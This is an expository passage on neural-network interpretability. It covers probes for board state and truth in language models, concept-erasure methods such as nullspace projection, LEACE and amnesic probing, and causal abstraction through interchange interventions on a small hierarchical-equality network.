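*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether Othello-GPT contains more than one linear encoding of the board. A linear probe reached 99.4 percent accuracy. The researchers then removed the part of each activation that lay along the probe's directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe reached only 33 percent, which they describe as no better than random. This is good evidence against a second linear encoding of the same labels, but a linear probe could not have detected a nonlinear one.

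Even a unique encoding can have more than one description. The linear probes treat the board as 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has one vector for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the three labels. It converts an activation into a matrix *B*, and the score for square *s* having label *c* is:

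score(*s*, *c*) = *r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀

where *r*ₛ is the square's vector and *f*꜀ is the label's vector. "D4 is mine" is then a combination of two reusable parts, "D4" and "mine", and not a single item.

With enough dimensions, this probe only restates the 192 directions, so its success would add no evidence. A compressed version, with about 58 percent as many parameters as the linear probes, can't simply copy them, yet it still reached 99 percent accuracy. Its vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, and about 60 percent of their nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares. Lee and colleagues tested whether the probe itself had produced this pattern by training it on artificial activations with a random vector for each combination of square and label. Distances between rows and columns then explained 24 percent of the variation in similarity between the squares' vectors,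 compared with 54 percent for Othello-GPT.

Lee and colleagues' compressed probe shows that Othello-GPT's activations fit a more structured description of the board, as combinations of squares and labels, which was supplied by a person who understood board games. They acknowledge that a researcher has to know what structure to look for before training such a probe, and they do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores the board this way.

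Labels that work for one game may also fail for another. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents the puzzle by row, column and box, the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than cell by cell as Othello-GPT represents its board. A researcher who labelled individual cells, as in the Othello work, could have missed this.

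### Probes for truth

Truth is harder to label than an Othello board, because no program can work out whether an arbitrary sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements.

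In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined this failure layer by layer in a 32-layer Llama model. They trained linear probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and used AUROC to measure how well the probes ranked true sentences above false ones. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers, trained on the same affirmative sentences, ranked the negated ones well.

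A probe that had found nothing relevant would score about 0.5, so a score near 0 means that the early probes were tracking something closely related to truth. They could have been tracking whether the city and the country belong together, which would produce this result. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with the right country, but only the first is true. The word "not" changes how matching relates to truth, just as whose turn it is changes how colour relates to ownership in Othello. The training sentences contained no negations, so the labels for "true" and "the pair matches" were identical.

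Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which separates true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences, with one that reverses for negated sentences. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction was stronger. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 and proposed that models encode truth in a two-dimensional subspace, but Poulis and colleagues argue that this layer captures a transition in the model's processing. A researcher who probed only one layer could therefore have concluded that the network represents truth, something else, or a mixture, depending on the layer.

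Negated sentences don't separate truth from every other concept. A probe that appears to detect truth might instead detect whether a statement is widely believed or likely to be written. Some examples separate these readings:

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Often written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | yes | no |
| 37 × 89 = 3,293. | yes | no | no |
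| People use only a tenth of their brains. | no | yes | yes |

The last two rows are the most useful for distinguishing truth from common belief, but they are hard to interpret. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions work best when the model recalls facts and become unreliable when it has to compute and keep track of intermediate results. We would expect this if the probes tracked what people commonly believe, but also if they tracked truth and the model could not work out the harder answers.

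### The case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark, who argue that a linear truth direction exists, accept that the negation failures are a serious problem for the earlier classifiers. They write that those classifiers "may be identifying not truth, but other features that correlate with truth" (quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). They reply that better probes transfer to statements about other topics with different sentence structures. They also took their activations from places in the network where interventions had affected the output.

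Garg tested how much of this success the wording of the statements could explain. He trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the same statements, without activations. These classifiers were 97 to 99 percent accurate on two datasets that compare the sizes of numbers, so high probe scores within those datasets are weak evidence that the probes detect more than wording. But when he trained the text classifiers on the number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, they scored 49 percent, while the published probes reached 97 percent. The text classifiers scored 50 percent and the probes 96 to 99 percent when the training data were affirmative and negated sentences about cities and the test data were negated translations.

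These results make it very unlikely that the probes rely only on wording. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences also breaks the link between truth and matching pairs that misled the earlier probes. But the probes could still be tracking common belief instead of truth, because true statements about where cities are or what Spanish words mean are nearly always widely believed among people who know the subject.

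Other tests of whether probes generalise have had mixed results. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found strong generalisation across simple logical transformations but weaker generalisation to general-knowledge questions. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on one task transfer poorly but improve with training on more than 40 varied datasets. Ying and colleagues (2026) found that probes may not carry over between empirical, logical and fictional truth. In their own experiments, Poulis and colleagues found that instructing a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe learns and can make the probe generalise better to factual questions.

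A defender can accept all of this and still argue that the model has a general truth direction that forms only at certain layers, for questions it can answer. Probes from later layers partly support this, since they point in increasingly similar directions for simple factual tasks. But the defence makes it harder to say which results would count against the claim. Suppose an activation for "People use only a tenth of their brains" falls on the true side of the boundary. The activation is an error of the kind Harding's Misrepresentation criterion allows for if the network represents truth, but it is correct if the network represents common belief. As with "plural" and "ends in s", the researcher has to choose a concept before counting the result as a success or an error.

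If a researcher trains a deception probe on answers from a model instructed to lie, the answers labelled "deceptive" also fit the labels "was told to lie", "is playing a character" and "is saying something false". Someone can say something false without lying, as when writing a novel or making an honest mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines role-play and spurious correlations as sources of failure.

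### A definition of "world model"

Researchers often describe Othello-GPT's representation of the board as a world model, but they use the term in several ways. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses it to mean a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the researchers behind the original Othello study, proposed a stricter definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They separate the world from the data the network receives about it. For Othello-GPT, the world is the state of the game and the data is the list of moves.

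Suppose that *w* is a state of the world, α(*w*) is the data it produces, and *f*(α(*w*)) is the resulting activation. The network contains a world model if there are two suitably simple functions, φ and *g*, such that:

*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

The function φ produces a simplified description of the world, such as the owner of the disc on each square. The function *g*, like a probe, recovers the same description from the activation. In practice the two descriptions only need to agree approximately. The definition includes a requirement of simplicity because otherwise a researcher could choose any *g* and define φ to match it, which would make the definition trivial. If *g* must be linear, Othello-GPT has a world model in terms of mine, theirs and empty but not in terms of black, white and empty. If *g* can have a hidden layer, Othello-GPT has both.

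The definition doesn't name any particular concept. But when the world has no exact mathematical description, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest limiting φ to functions that a person can understand, and using human labellers to apply them. In one of their examples, a network trained on Amazon reviews has a single neuron that tracks whether the writer is positive or negative. Here φ is a person's judgement of the writer's sentiment, and *g* reads off the neuron's value. The people who label the reviews therefore have to understand the concept of sentiment.

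They add the condition that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input data. For example, a linear function of the list of moves can compute which squares are empty, so this part of Othello-GPT's board is not learned in their sense. The owner of each disc is a better candidate, since it depends on which discs the players have captured.

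Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise the same question about the claim that language models contain a map of the world, because statistics about which words occur together already carry geographical information. Garg ran a related test on the Llama-2 models. Short sequences of letters in place names explained 61 percent of the variation in world coordinates, but the probes recovered 63 to 77 percent of the remaining variation. For places in New York City, letters alone explained 33 percent, while the probes explained 22 percent for the smaller model and 36 percent for the larger one. The evidence that activations add information beyond the text is therefore much stronger for the world map than for the city map.

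The condition that a world model must be learned excludes some rival readings of truth probes, namely any property that a simple function could compute from a sentence's wording. A world model must also be emergent, meaning that no simple function could recover it from the network's output. This probably excludes "likely to be written", because a language model outputs probabilities for words, and adding their logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole sentence. But neither condition excludes "widely believed", because what people believe is a fact about the world, just as the location of Paris is, and a network could learn to represent either.

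Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causal if it determines some aspect of the output, but researchers still have to find out which aspect. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network trained on random walks through Manhattan whose activations contain a highly accurate street map. Interventions showed that the network uses its representation of the current intersection to choose legal turns. The researchers concluded that the map doesn't explain how a network navigates to a destination, because finding a route requires more than knowing which turns are legal.

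## Ablating a component and erasing information about a concept

To find out whether a network uses information that a probe can read, a researcher can remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. Researchers use the word "ablation" for two ways of doing this. In a component ablation, they choose a part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, and set it to a reference value. In concept erasure, they choose a concept Z and change the activations so that a given class of probes can no longer predict Z. Concept erasure requires labels for Z, whereas a component ablation requires only a location in the network.

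### Setting a component to a reference value

Suppose that *u* is a direction of length 1 and that an activation *h* measures *u*·*h* along it. Ablating the direction changes the activation to:

*h*′ = *h* + (*r* − *u*·*h*)*u*

where *r* is the reference value. The new activation measures *r* along *u* and stays the same in every perpendicular direction. To ablate a single neuron, the researcher takes *u* to be that neuron's coordinate.

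The formula doesn't depend on what the direction represents. If the researcher then reports the change in the model's average loss on ordinary text, the whole result can be stated without naming Z. Lakretz and colleagues set unit 776 to zero, a step that can also be described without mentioning grammar, although their measure of accuracy was defined in terms of it.

The reference value affects what a component seems to do. Suppose a unit has the value 9 when the subject is singular and 11 when it is plural, and the later layers choose a plural verb whenever the value is above 10. If the unit is set to 0, the network gets every plural sentence wrong and every singular one right, so the unit looks like a "plural" unit. If it is set to 20, the network gets only the singular sentences wrong, and the same unit looks like a "singular" unit. An asymmetry like the one between units 776 and 988 could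 therefore partly reflect the choice of zero as the reference value.

Many researchers use the unit's average value instead. In this example, the average is 10 if singular and plural subjects are equally common, which favours neither verb form. But if three-quarters of the sentences have singular subjects, the average is 9.5, and the network again chooses singular verbs throughout. A researcher who wants a balanced average has to know which sentences have plural subjects, so a component ablation can depend on Z through the reference value. Researchers can also use the unit's value on a randomly chosen sentence. The unit then has a value that really occurs, but the output often doesn't change, because the chosen sentence may have a subject of the same grammatical number.

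Harding points out two ways the result of an intervention can mislead. The edited activation may be so unlike the usual ones that the later layers behave strangely, and then the damage is weak evidence of the component's normal role. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the loss, making a component the network normally uses seem unimportant.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) found that how a unit in an image-recognition network responds can be a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. In the four networks studied, including AlexNet and ResNet101, linear probes identified highly selective units, which respond mainly to particular classes of image, as the most important. Yet ablating these units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. Ablating groups of units showed a weak relationship between the units that probes identified as important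 and those that ablation did. A unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better. The use of zero as the reference value may partly explain these results, since setting a unit to zero changes little if it is already close to zero on most images.

### Erasing a concept one direction at a time

Concept erasure is defined in terms of the concept being erased. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) defines an "ablate" function that takes an internal representation and a concept, and removes the part of the representation that encodes the concept.

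They implemented the function with iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's directions, so that the probe gives the same answer for every input.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

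In the twelve-word example from the discussion of probes, this erases information about spelling along with plurality. The first number of each activation in that invented network follows plurality, and the second follows whether the word ends in "s". A probe that separates singular from plural words as widely as possible uses only the first number, so the first projection sets that number to zero. But most of the plural words also end in "s", so a new probe can use the second number to classify eight of the twelve words correctly, compared with six by guessing. The second projection therefore sets the second number to zero as well, and every activation becomes (0, 0).

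### Least-squares erasure and zero covariance

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed a method that changes the activations as little as possible. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, uses the covariance between each number in the activation and Z. If Z is 1 for plural words and 0 for singular ones, the covariance for the *i*-th number is:

Cov(*h*ᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (average *h*ᵢ for plural words − average *h*ᵢ for all words)

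The covariance is zero exactly when plural and singular words have the same average. Belrose and colleagues prove that when this holds for every number in the activation, and only then, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. They call activations that meet this condition linearly guarded. The theorem covers cross-entropy and every other convex loss.

The proof in one direction is short. A linear probe's average score for a class is the score it gives to the average activation of that class. With a convex loss, the probe therefore does at least as well if every activation is replaced by its class average. If all the classes have the same average, this replacement gives the probe the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

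An eraser that multiplies activations by a matrix *P* and adds a constant vector meets the condition if and only if *P*Σ = 0, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the activations and the labels. Many erasers satisfy this, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*QW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *Q* selects the part correlated with Z, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result resets the part correlated with Z to its average, much as a mean ablation resets a neuron.

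For the twelve words, LEACE turns the activation (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (0, *x*₂ − *x*₁/3):

| Words | Plural | Original | One projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| cats, dogs, cars, books | yes | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2/3) |
| mice, children | yes | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −4/3) |
| cat, dog, car, book | no | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −2/3) |
| bus, glass | no | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 4/3) |

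After LEACE, both the plural and the singular words average (0, 0). The second number is still positive for every word that ends in "s" and negative for every other word, so the information about spelling remains. Guessing that the words ending in "s" are plural and the others singular is still right for eight of the twelve. The theorem allows this because it concerns losses like cross-entropy, not accuracy.

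A probe with a hidden layer can do better still, because the four groups of words have four different values after the edit, and those values determine which words are plural. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, makes the same point about real activations and tests its erasures with nonlinear probes as well. A network's later layers are nonlinear too, so they might recover a concept that LEACE has hidden from linear probes. Belrose and colleagues therefore also propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn.

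*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares several other erasers, which impose different conditions. RLACE trains a linear probe to predict Z while adjusting a projection of limited rank to make the prediction fail. SPLINCE meets the same covariance condition as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task labels, so a researcher who uses it has to specify two concepts.

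If Z has enough dimensions, even the smallest possible change can erase the whole activation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case where Z has as many dimensions as the activation and the matrix of covariances between the two is invertible. The only linear map that meets the condition then sends every activation to zero, even though some of the covariances are small.

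All these methods depend on the inputs used to fit them. If the researcher fits an eraser to only the eight words from "cats" to "book", both nullspace projection and LEACE remove the direction (1, 1). The eight words become indistinguishable, but "mice" stays at (1, −1) and "bus" at (−1, 1), so plurality is still easy to read from the words that were left out. The eraser would be the same if the researcher had called the concept "ends in s". In a related objection, Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe may rely on features that accompany the concept, so removing what the probe uses can leave the concept in place and destroy other useful features.

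### Harding's test for use

Harding tests the Use criterion by asking whether the output would get worse if a researcher reduced the information that an activation carries about Z and left the activation otherwise unchanged. Harding gives a formal condition for each half of this test.

The "ablate" condition says that the intervention has to make probes for Z less certain. Let *a*(*h*) be the activation after the intervention and *g*(*h*) the probabilities that a probe assigns to the labels. The condition is:

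H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)) for every successful and plausible probe *g*

The entropy H is low when a probe gives one answer a high probability, whether or not that answer is right. In the miniature example, a probe that gives "cats" an 88 percent probability of being plural has an entropy of 0.53 bits. After the first projection, it gives 50 percent, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The condition requires only that entropy rise, so it is weaker than requiring complete erasure.

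The control condition says that probes for every other property Y should give almost the same probabilities as before:

KL(*g*_Y(*h*) ‖ *g*_Y(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

The network uses its information about Z on an input if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse.

Deciding which probes to include is difficult. A researcher can write down every calculation the later layers perform on an activation and still not know how they use plurality, because they handle it along with many other properties. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways the rest of the network might decode Z, and requires that all the successful and plausible ones become less certain about Z. If the later layers are linear, the probes should be linear too. Otherwise an intervention could hide Z from every probe the researcher tried without hiding it from the network, and the unchanged output would wrongly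 suggest that the network does not use Z.

Nobody can test every plausible probe, and Harding leaves open exactly which probes count as plausible. But a researcher can train many probes and treat them as a sample. A researcher could also set randomly chosen neurons to zero while training a probe, so that it learns to use several encodings of the same property instead of just one.

Another difficulty is that leaving the activation "otherwise unchanged" can conflict with complete erasure, because the same activations can carry several properties at once. In the example of the twelve words, one projection leaves the second number alone, so a probe for spelling gives the same outputs as before, but the words' spelling still provides evidence about plurality. A second projection removes that evidence but reduces the spelling probe to chance. LEACE falls between the two. If the spelling probe originally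 assigns 88 percent probability to each word's correct label, after LEACE it assigns 79 percent for "cats" and 94 percent for "mice".

No intervention could meet the control condition if it were taken literally. "Plural, except that 'mice' counts as singular" is a different property from "plural", but an edit that makes probes uncertain about one will make them uncertain about the other. Harding accepts that researchers must choose a finite list of properties, and recommends a long one that includes any property that could plausibly explain the network's behaviour. Researchers can also prefer small edits, and compare their effect on the other probes with that of random edits of the same size. Harding suggests that if two properties are so closely correlated that no edit separates them, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

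The control condition makes the evidence depend on more concepts. To show that an edit removed only information about grammatical number, a researcher also needs labels for sentence structure, spelling and whatever else might explain the result. As with control tasks, the researcher would not test for a rival property that nobody had thought of.

Harding considers nullspace projection only a rough approximation to the ideal intervention. It removes only information that linear probes can read. It also makes the probes for Z as uncertain as possible, which is more than the "ablate" condition requires and can disturb other properties. It may still give useful coarse-grained evidence about whether the network uses information about Z.

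### Amnesic probing and the random-direction control

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known erasure experiment of this period. They used nullspace projection to erase six linguistic properties, one at a time, from BERT's last hidden layer, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Only the word-prediction layer comes after this point, so linear probes are more plausible stand-ins for the rest of the network here than at an early layer.

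Some of the damage could come simply from removing so many directions. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage as erasing the property, they concluded that there was no evidence that the model uses it. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly. The results in percent were as follows:

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
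|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The two phrase properties show most clearly why a probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model uses a property. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, but erasing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. Across all six properties, they found almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and how much erasing the property worsened BERT's predictions, though six properties are too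 few to rule out a moderate correlation.

The random control also changes which property looks most important. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy the most, but it required removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Erasure lowered accuracy by only 5 points more than random removal for grammatical relations, compared with 44 points more for the 45 part-of-speech tags and 28 for the 12 coarser ones. The evidence of use is therefore by far the strongest for part of speech. The evidence about grammatical relations is weak because accuracy had little further to fall after the random removal.

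In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy before erasure was about 57 percent. Erasing grammatical relations reduced it to 4.67 percent, the same as random removal did, so by the researchers' rule there is no evidence that BERT uses this information when the word is masked. Erasing either phrase property reduced accuracy by 1 or 2 points, slightly more than random removal did.

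Removing the same number of random directions is only a partial control. Activations may vary much more along the directions a probe finds than along random ones, so removing the probe's directions may change the activations more. Harding suggests a comparison with random edits that move the activation by the same distance, which would control for this.

As a further control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the erasure removed more than the intended property. They added the correct label for each word back to the edited activation, as a vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the word-prediction layer. For unmasked words, accuracy returned to between 92 and 98 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 percent, so erasing grammatical relations had evidently removed other information too. A full recovery is harder to interpret, because the labels are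 new information for the retrained layer. Adding labels without erasing anything also raised accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

Word accuracy does not depend on grammatical categories, since the right word is simply the one in the text. Amnesic probing therefore needs Z to edit the activations but not to measure the result. Lakretz and colleagues, by contrast, ablated a unit without using grammar but measured the effect on agreement. In a 2022 study, Lasri and colleagues removed grammatical number from BERT's activations and tested the model on subject–verb agreement, which requires number. They concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, and that it encodes the number of nouns and of verbs separately. Choosing a task that requires the property makes damage easier to interpret, but the experiment then needs the concept for both the edit and the measurement.

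Lovering and Pavlick tested similar requirements on image networks. They generated pictures in 18 classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a style of stroke, such as a ring of ovals with fuzzy edges. Their modularity test, which resembles Harding's "ablate" and control conditions, required that after they erased one of these concepts, a probe could no longer detect it but other probes could still detect the rest. Their causality test required that the network also become unable to classify pictures from the classes that involve the erased concept, but still classify the others. The networks passed the modularity test but failed the causality test. However, Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most important direction for each concept, so the erasure method may have caused the failure. They note that their tests assess the network and the analysis tools together.

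### Readable directions that have no effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied how probe scores and causal effects develop during training in six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. From step 1,000 onward, linear probes in models of every size could almost perfectly read the variable that determined the right answer, with an AUROC of at least 0.990.

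Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer relative to its strongest competitor. As a control, Xun added random vectors of the same length at the same place. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random vectors. Four of the five exceptions were negative and occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth, in the largest model at step 8,000, was positive and had disappeared by step 16,000.

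According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but the results give little evidence that they become causal. About two of 48 comparisons would fall outside two standard deviations by chance. The measurements were also least sensitive for the two largest models, where the noise exceeded the largest effect in the study.

The study also does not rule out that the models use the variable. Xun added a vector to the activations and removed nothing from them, so the experiment does not test Harding's Use criterion. A model could fail to respond to the added vector and still depend on information already in its activations. The vector's size relative to the activations also changed during training. In the largest model, activations typically measured 0.038 along the probe's direction at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end, so the same vector was 26 times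 the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end.

### Describing an eraser without the concept

A fitted eraser is only a matrix and perhaps a constant vector, so the result for the 12 part-of-speech tags can be stated without mentioning grammar. Multiplying BERT's last-layer activations by the matrix, which removes 264 directions, lowers word accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 percent, while matrices that remove 264 random directions lower it only to 89.65 percent. This statement describes the erasure as an ablation, and anyone with the matrix could check it.

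This designation keeps the causal evidence but leaves out the claim that linear probes can no longer predict parts of speech. The researcher could add that claim by referring to a file of labels, but as with probes, the file would not cover new text.

The matrix is also specific to one layer of one network. The coordinates of another network's activations have no particular relation to BERT's, even if both networks use parts of speech in the same way. To repeat the experiment on the other network, a researcher would need the part-of-speech labels again to fit a new eraser.

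## Swapping internal states and matching them to an algorithm

An eraser fitted to BERT is useless on another network, but two different networks can carry out the same algorithm. Many researchers who use interchange interventions rely on this. They write down an algorithm with intermediate variables, match each variable to part of a network, and test whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this method, suggests another way to leave out a concept's name, which is to specify a variable by how the algorithm calculates it and what it affects.

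### High-level models and alignment maps

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To intervene on a variable, a researcher overrides its rule and fixes its value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have given to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded.

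A simple circuit solves the task. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1, and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

This circuit is the high-level model. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are its units. An alignment map connects the two. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the low-level variables into groups, one for each high-level variable, with a function for each group that converts its values into a value of that high-level variable. Some low-level variables may not belong to any of these groups.

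The two models also have to respond to interventions in the same way:

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ converts a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and converting the result must therefore give the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that. If this holds for every intervention the alignment covers, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

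### A network that fits the circuit

Geiger and colleagues built a small network that fits the circuit exactly. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)  *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄)  *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

Let *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, which is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, and let *b* = *h*₃ + *h*₄. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

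Y = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

At least one copy of the paper shows the last two weights as +0.99, but the network matches the circuit only if they are −0.99. With +0.99, the network would output 1.98 for two unequal pairs, which counts as 0, whereas the circuit outputs 1.

The alignment map assigns *h*₁ and *h*₂ to B₁, which is 1 if the two units have equal values. It assigns *h*₃ and *h*₄ to B₂ in the same way. C is 1 if Y is 0, and 0 if Y is positive. The map doesn't assign the second hidden layer to any variable.

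Now take (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base input and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source input, and replace the base values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the source values:

| Run | *h*₁ to *h*₄ | Y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from source | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is 0 for both original inputs but 1 after the swap, as the circuit predicts when B₁ comes from the source and B₂ from the base. The swap therefore does more than copy the source's answer into the base run.

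Researchers summarise many such tests as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after matching swaps. The small network has 16 possible inputs and so 256 pairs, and its IIA for B₁ is 100 percent. Swapping *h*₁ alone would give only 69 percent, because *h*₁ registers a difference only when the first input is larger. Making no change would give 50 percent, since the source and base have the same value of B₁ in half of the pairs, so an IIA of 50 percent on this task is no evidence for an alignment.

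### A variable without an everyday name

Suppose the third and fourth inputs record the expressions on two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Geiger and colleagues argue that B₂ then represents whether the expressions are the same, and that its place in the circuit gives it this content. They apply the three criteria that Harding proposed earlier. B₂ carries information about whether the expressions match, and the circuit uses this information to get the answer. B₂ can also be wrong. If both faces smile but a researcher sets B₂ to 0, the circuit gives the wrong answer. On this view, *h*₃ and *h*₄ inherit the content of B₂ because they have the same causes and effects as B₂.

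A researcher can describe B₂ without the word "same" by stating that it is 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rule for C also has only four cases. As with the list of vowels, a statement by extension loses nothing when the list is complete. The claim about the network then resembles a Ramsey sentence: there is a variable that depends on the inputs in this way and affects the answer in that way. This claim is harder to satisfy than the earlier Ramsey sentence about BERT because it includes the rules for the surrounding variables. However, the mathematician Max Newman objected that claims about structure alone are too easy to satisfy.

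Geiger and colleagues take for granted what the inputs and outputs represent. If the third and fourth inputs recorded the directions of two arrows, B₂ would represent whether the arrows point the same way, even though the circuit would be unchanged. A researcher who does not want to mention faces or arrows can describe the inputs as numbers or tokens instead.

Identifying a variable by its place in an algorithm is less helpful for a concept like "plural". An algorithm for choosing verbs might have a variable P, which is 1 if the subject is plural, and a rule that selects "greet" if P is 1 and "greets" if it is 0. The effect of P on the verb is easy to describe without the concept. But the rule that computes P from the sentence is the concept itself, and the researcher needs that rule to run the algorithm on a new sentence. Causal abstraction works best for stating the evidence without the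 concept when a short program can compute the variable from the input, as it can for equality.

### Recarving one causal model into another

A variable's place in a model depends on the model's other variables, and the same computation can allow more than one set of variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for hierarchical equality. Its variable D₁, like B₁, is 1 if the first pair match. Its other variable, D₂, depends directly on all four inputs and equals the final answer, and the output copies it.

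Nothing in the second circuit depends on D₁, so swapping its value never changes the output. By that test, the circuit does not use the information about whether the first pair match. Yet there is a one-to-one conversion from the states of the second circuit to those of the first:

B₁ = D₁
B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so the conversion gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, the same values as in the first circuit. Interventions also carry over, but they become more complicated. To set B₁ to 1, a researcher has to fix D₁ at 1 and replace the rule for D₂ with "1 if A₃ = A₄".

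Geiger and colleagues call such a change of variables a translation. They propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. Whether the second circuit implements the first therefore depends on which translations the researcher permits.

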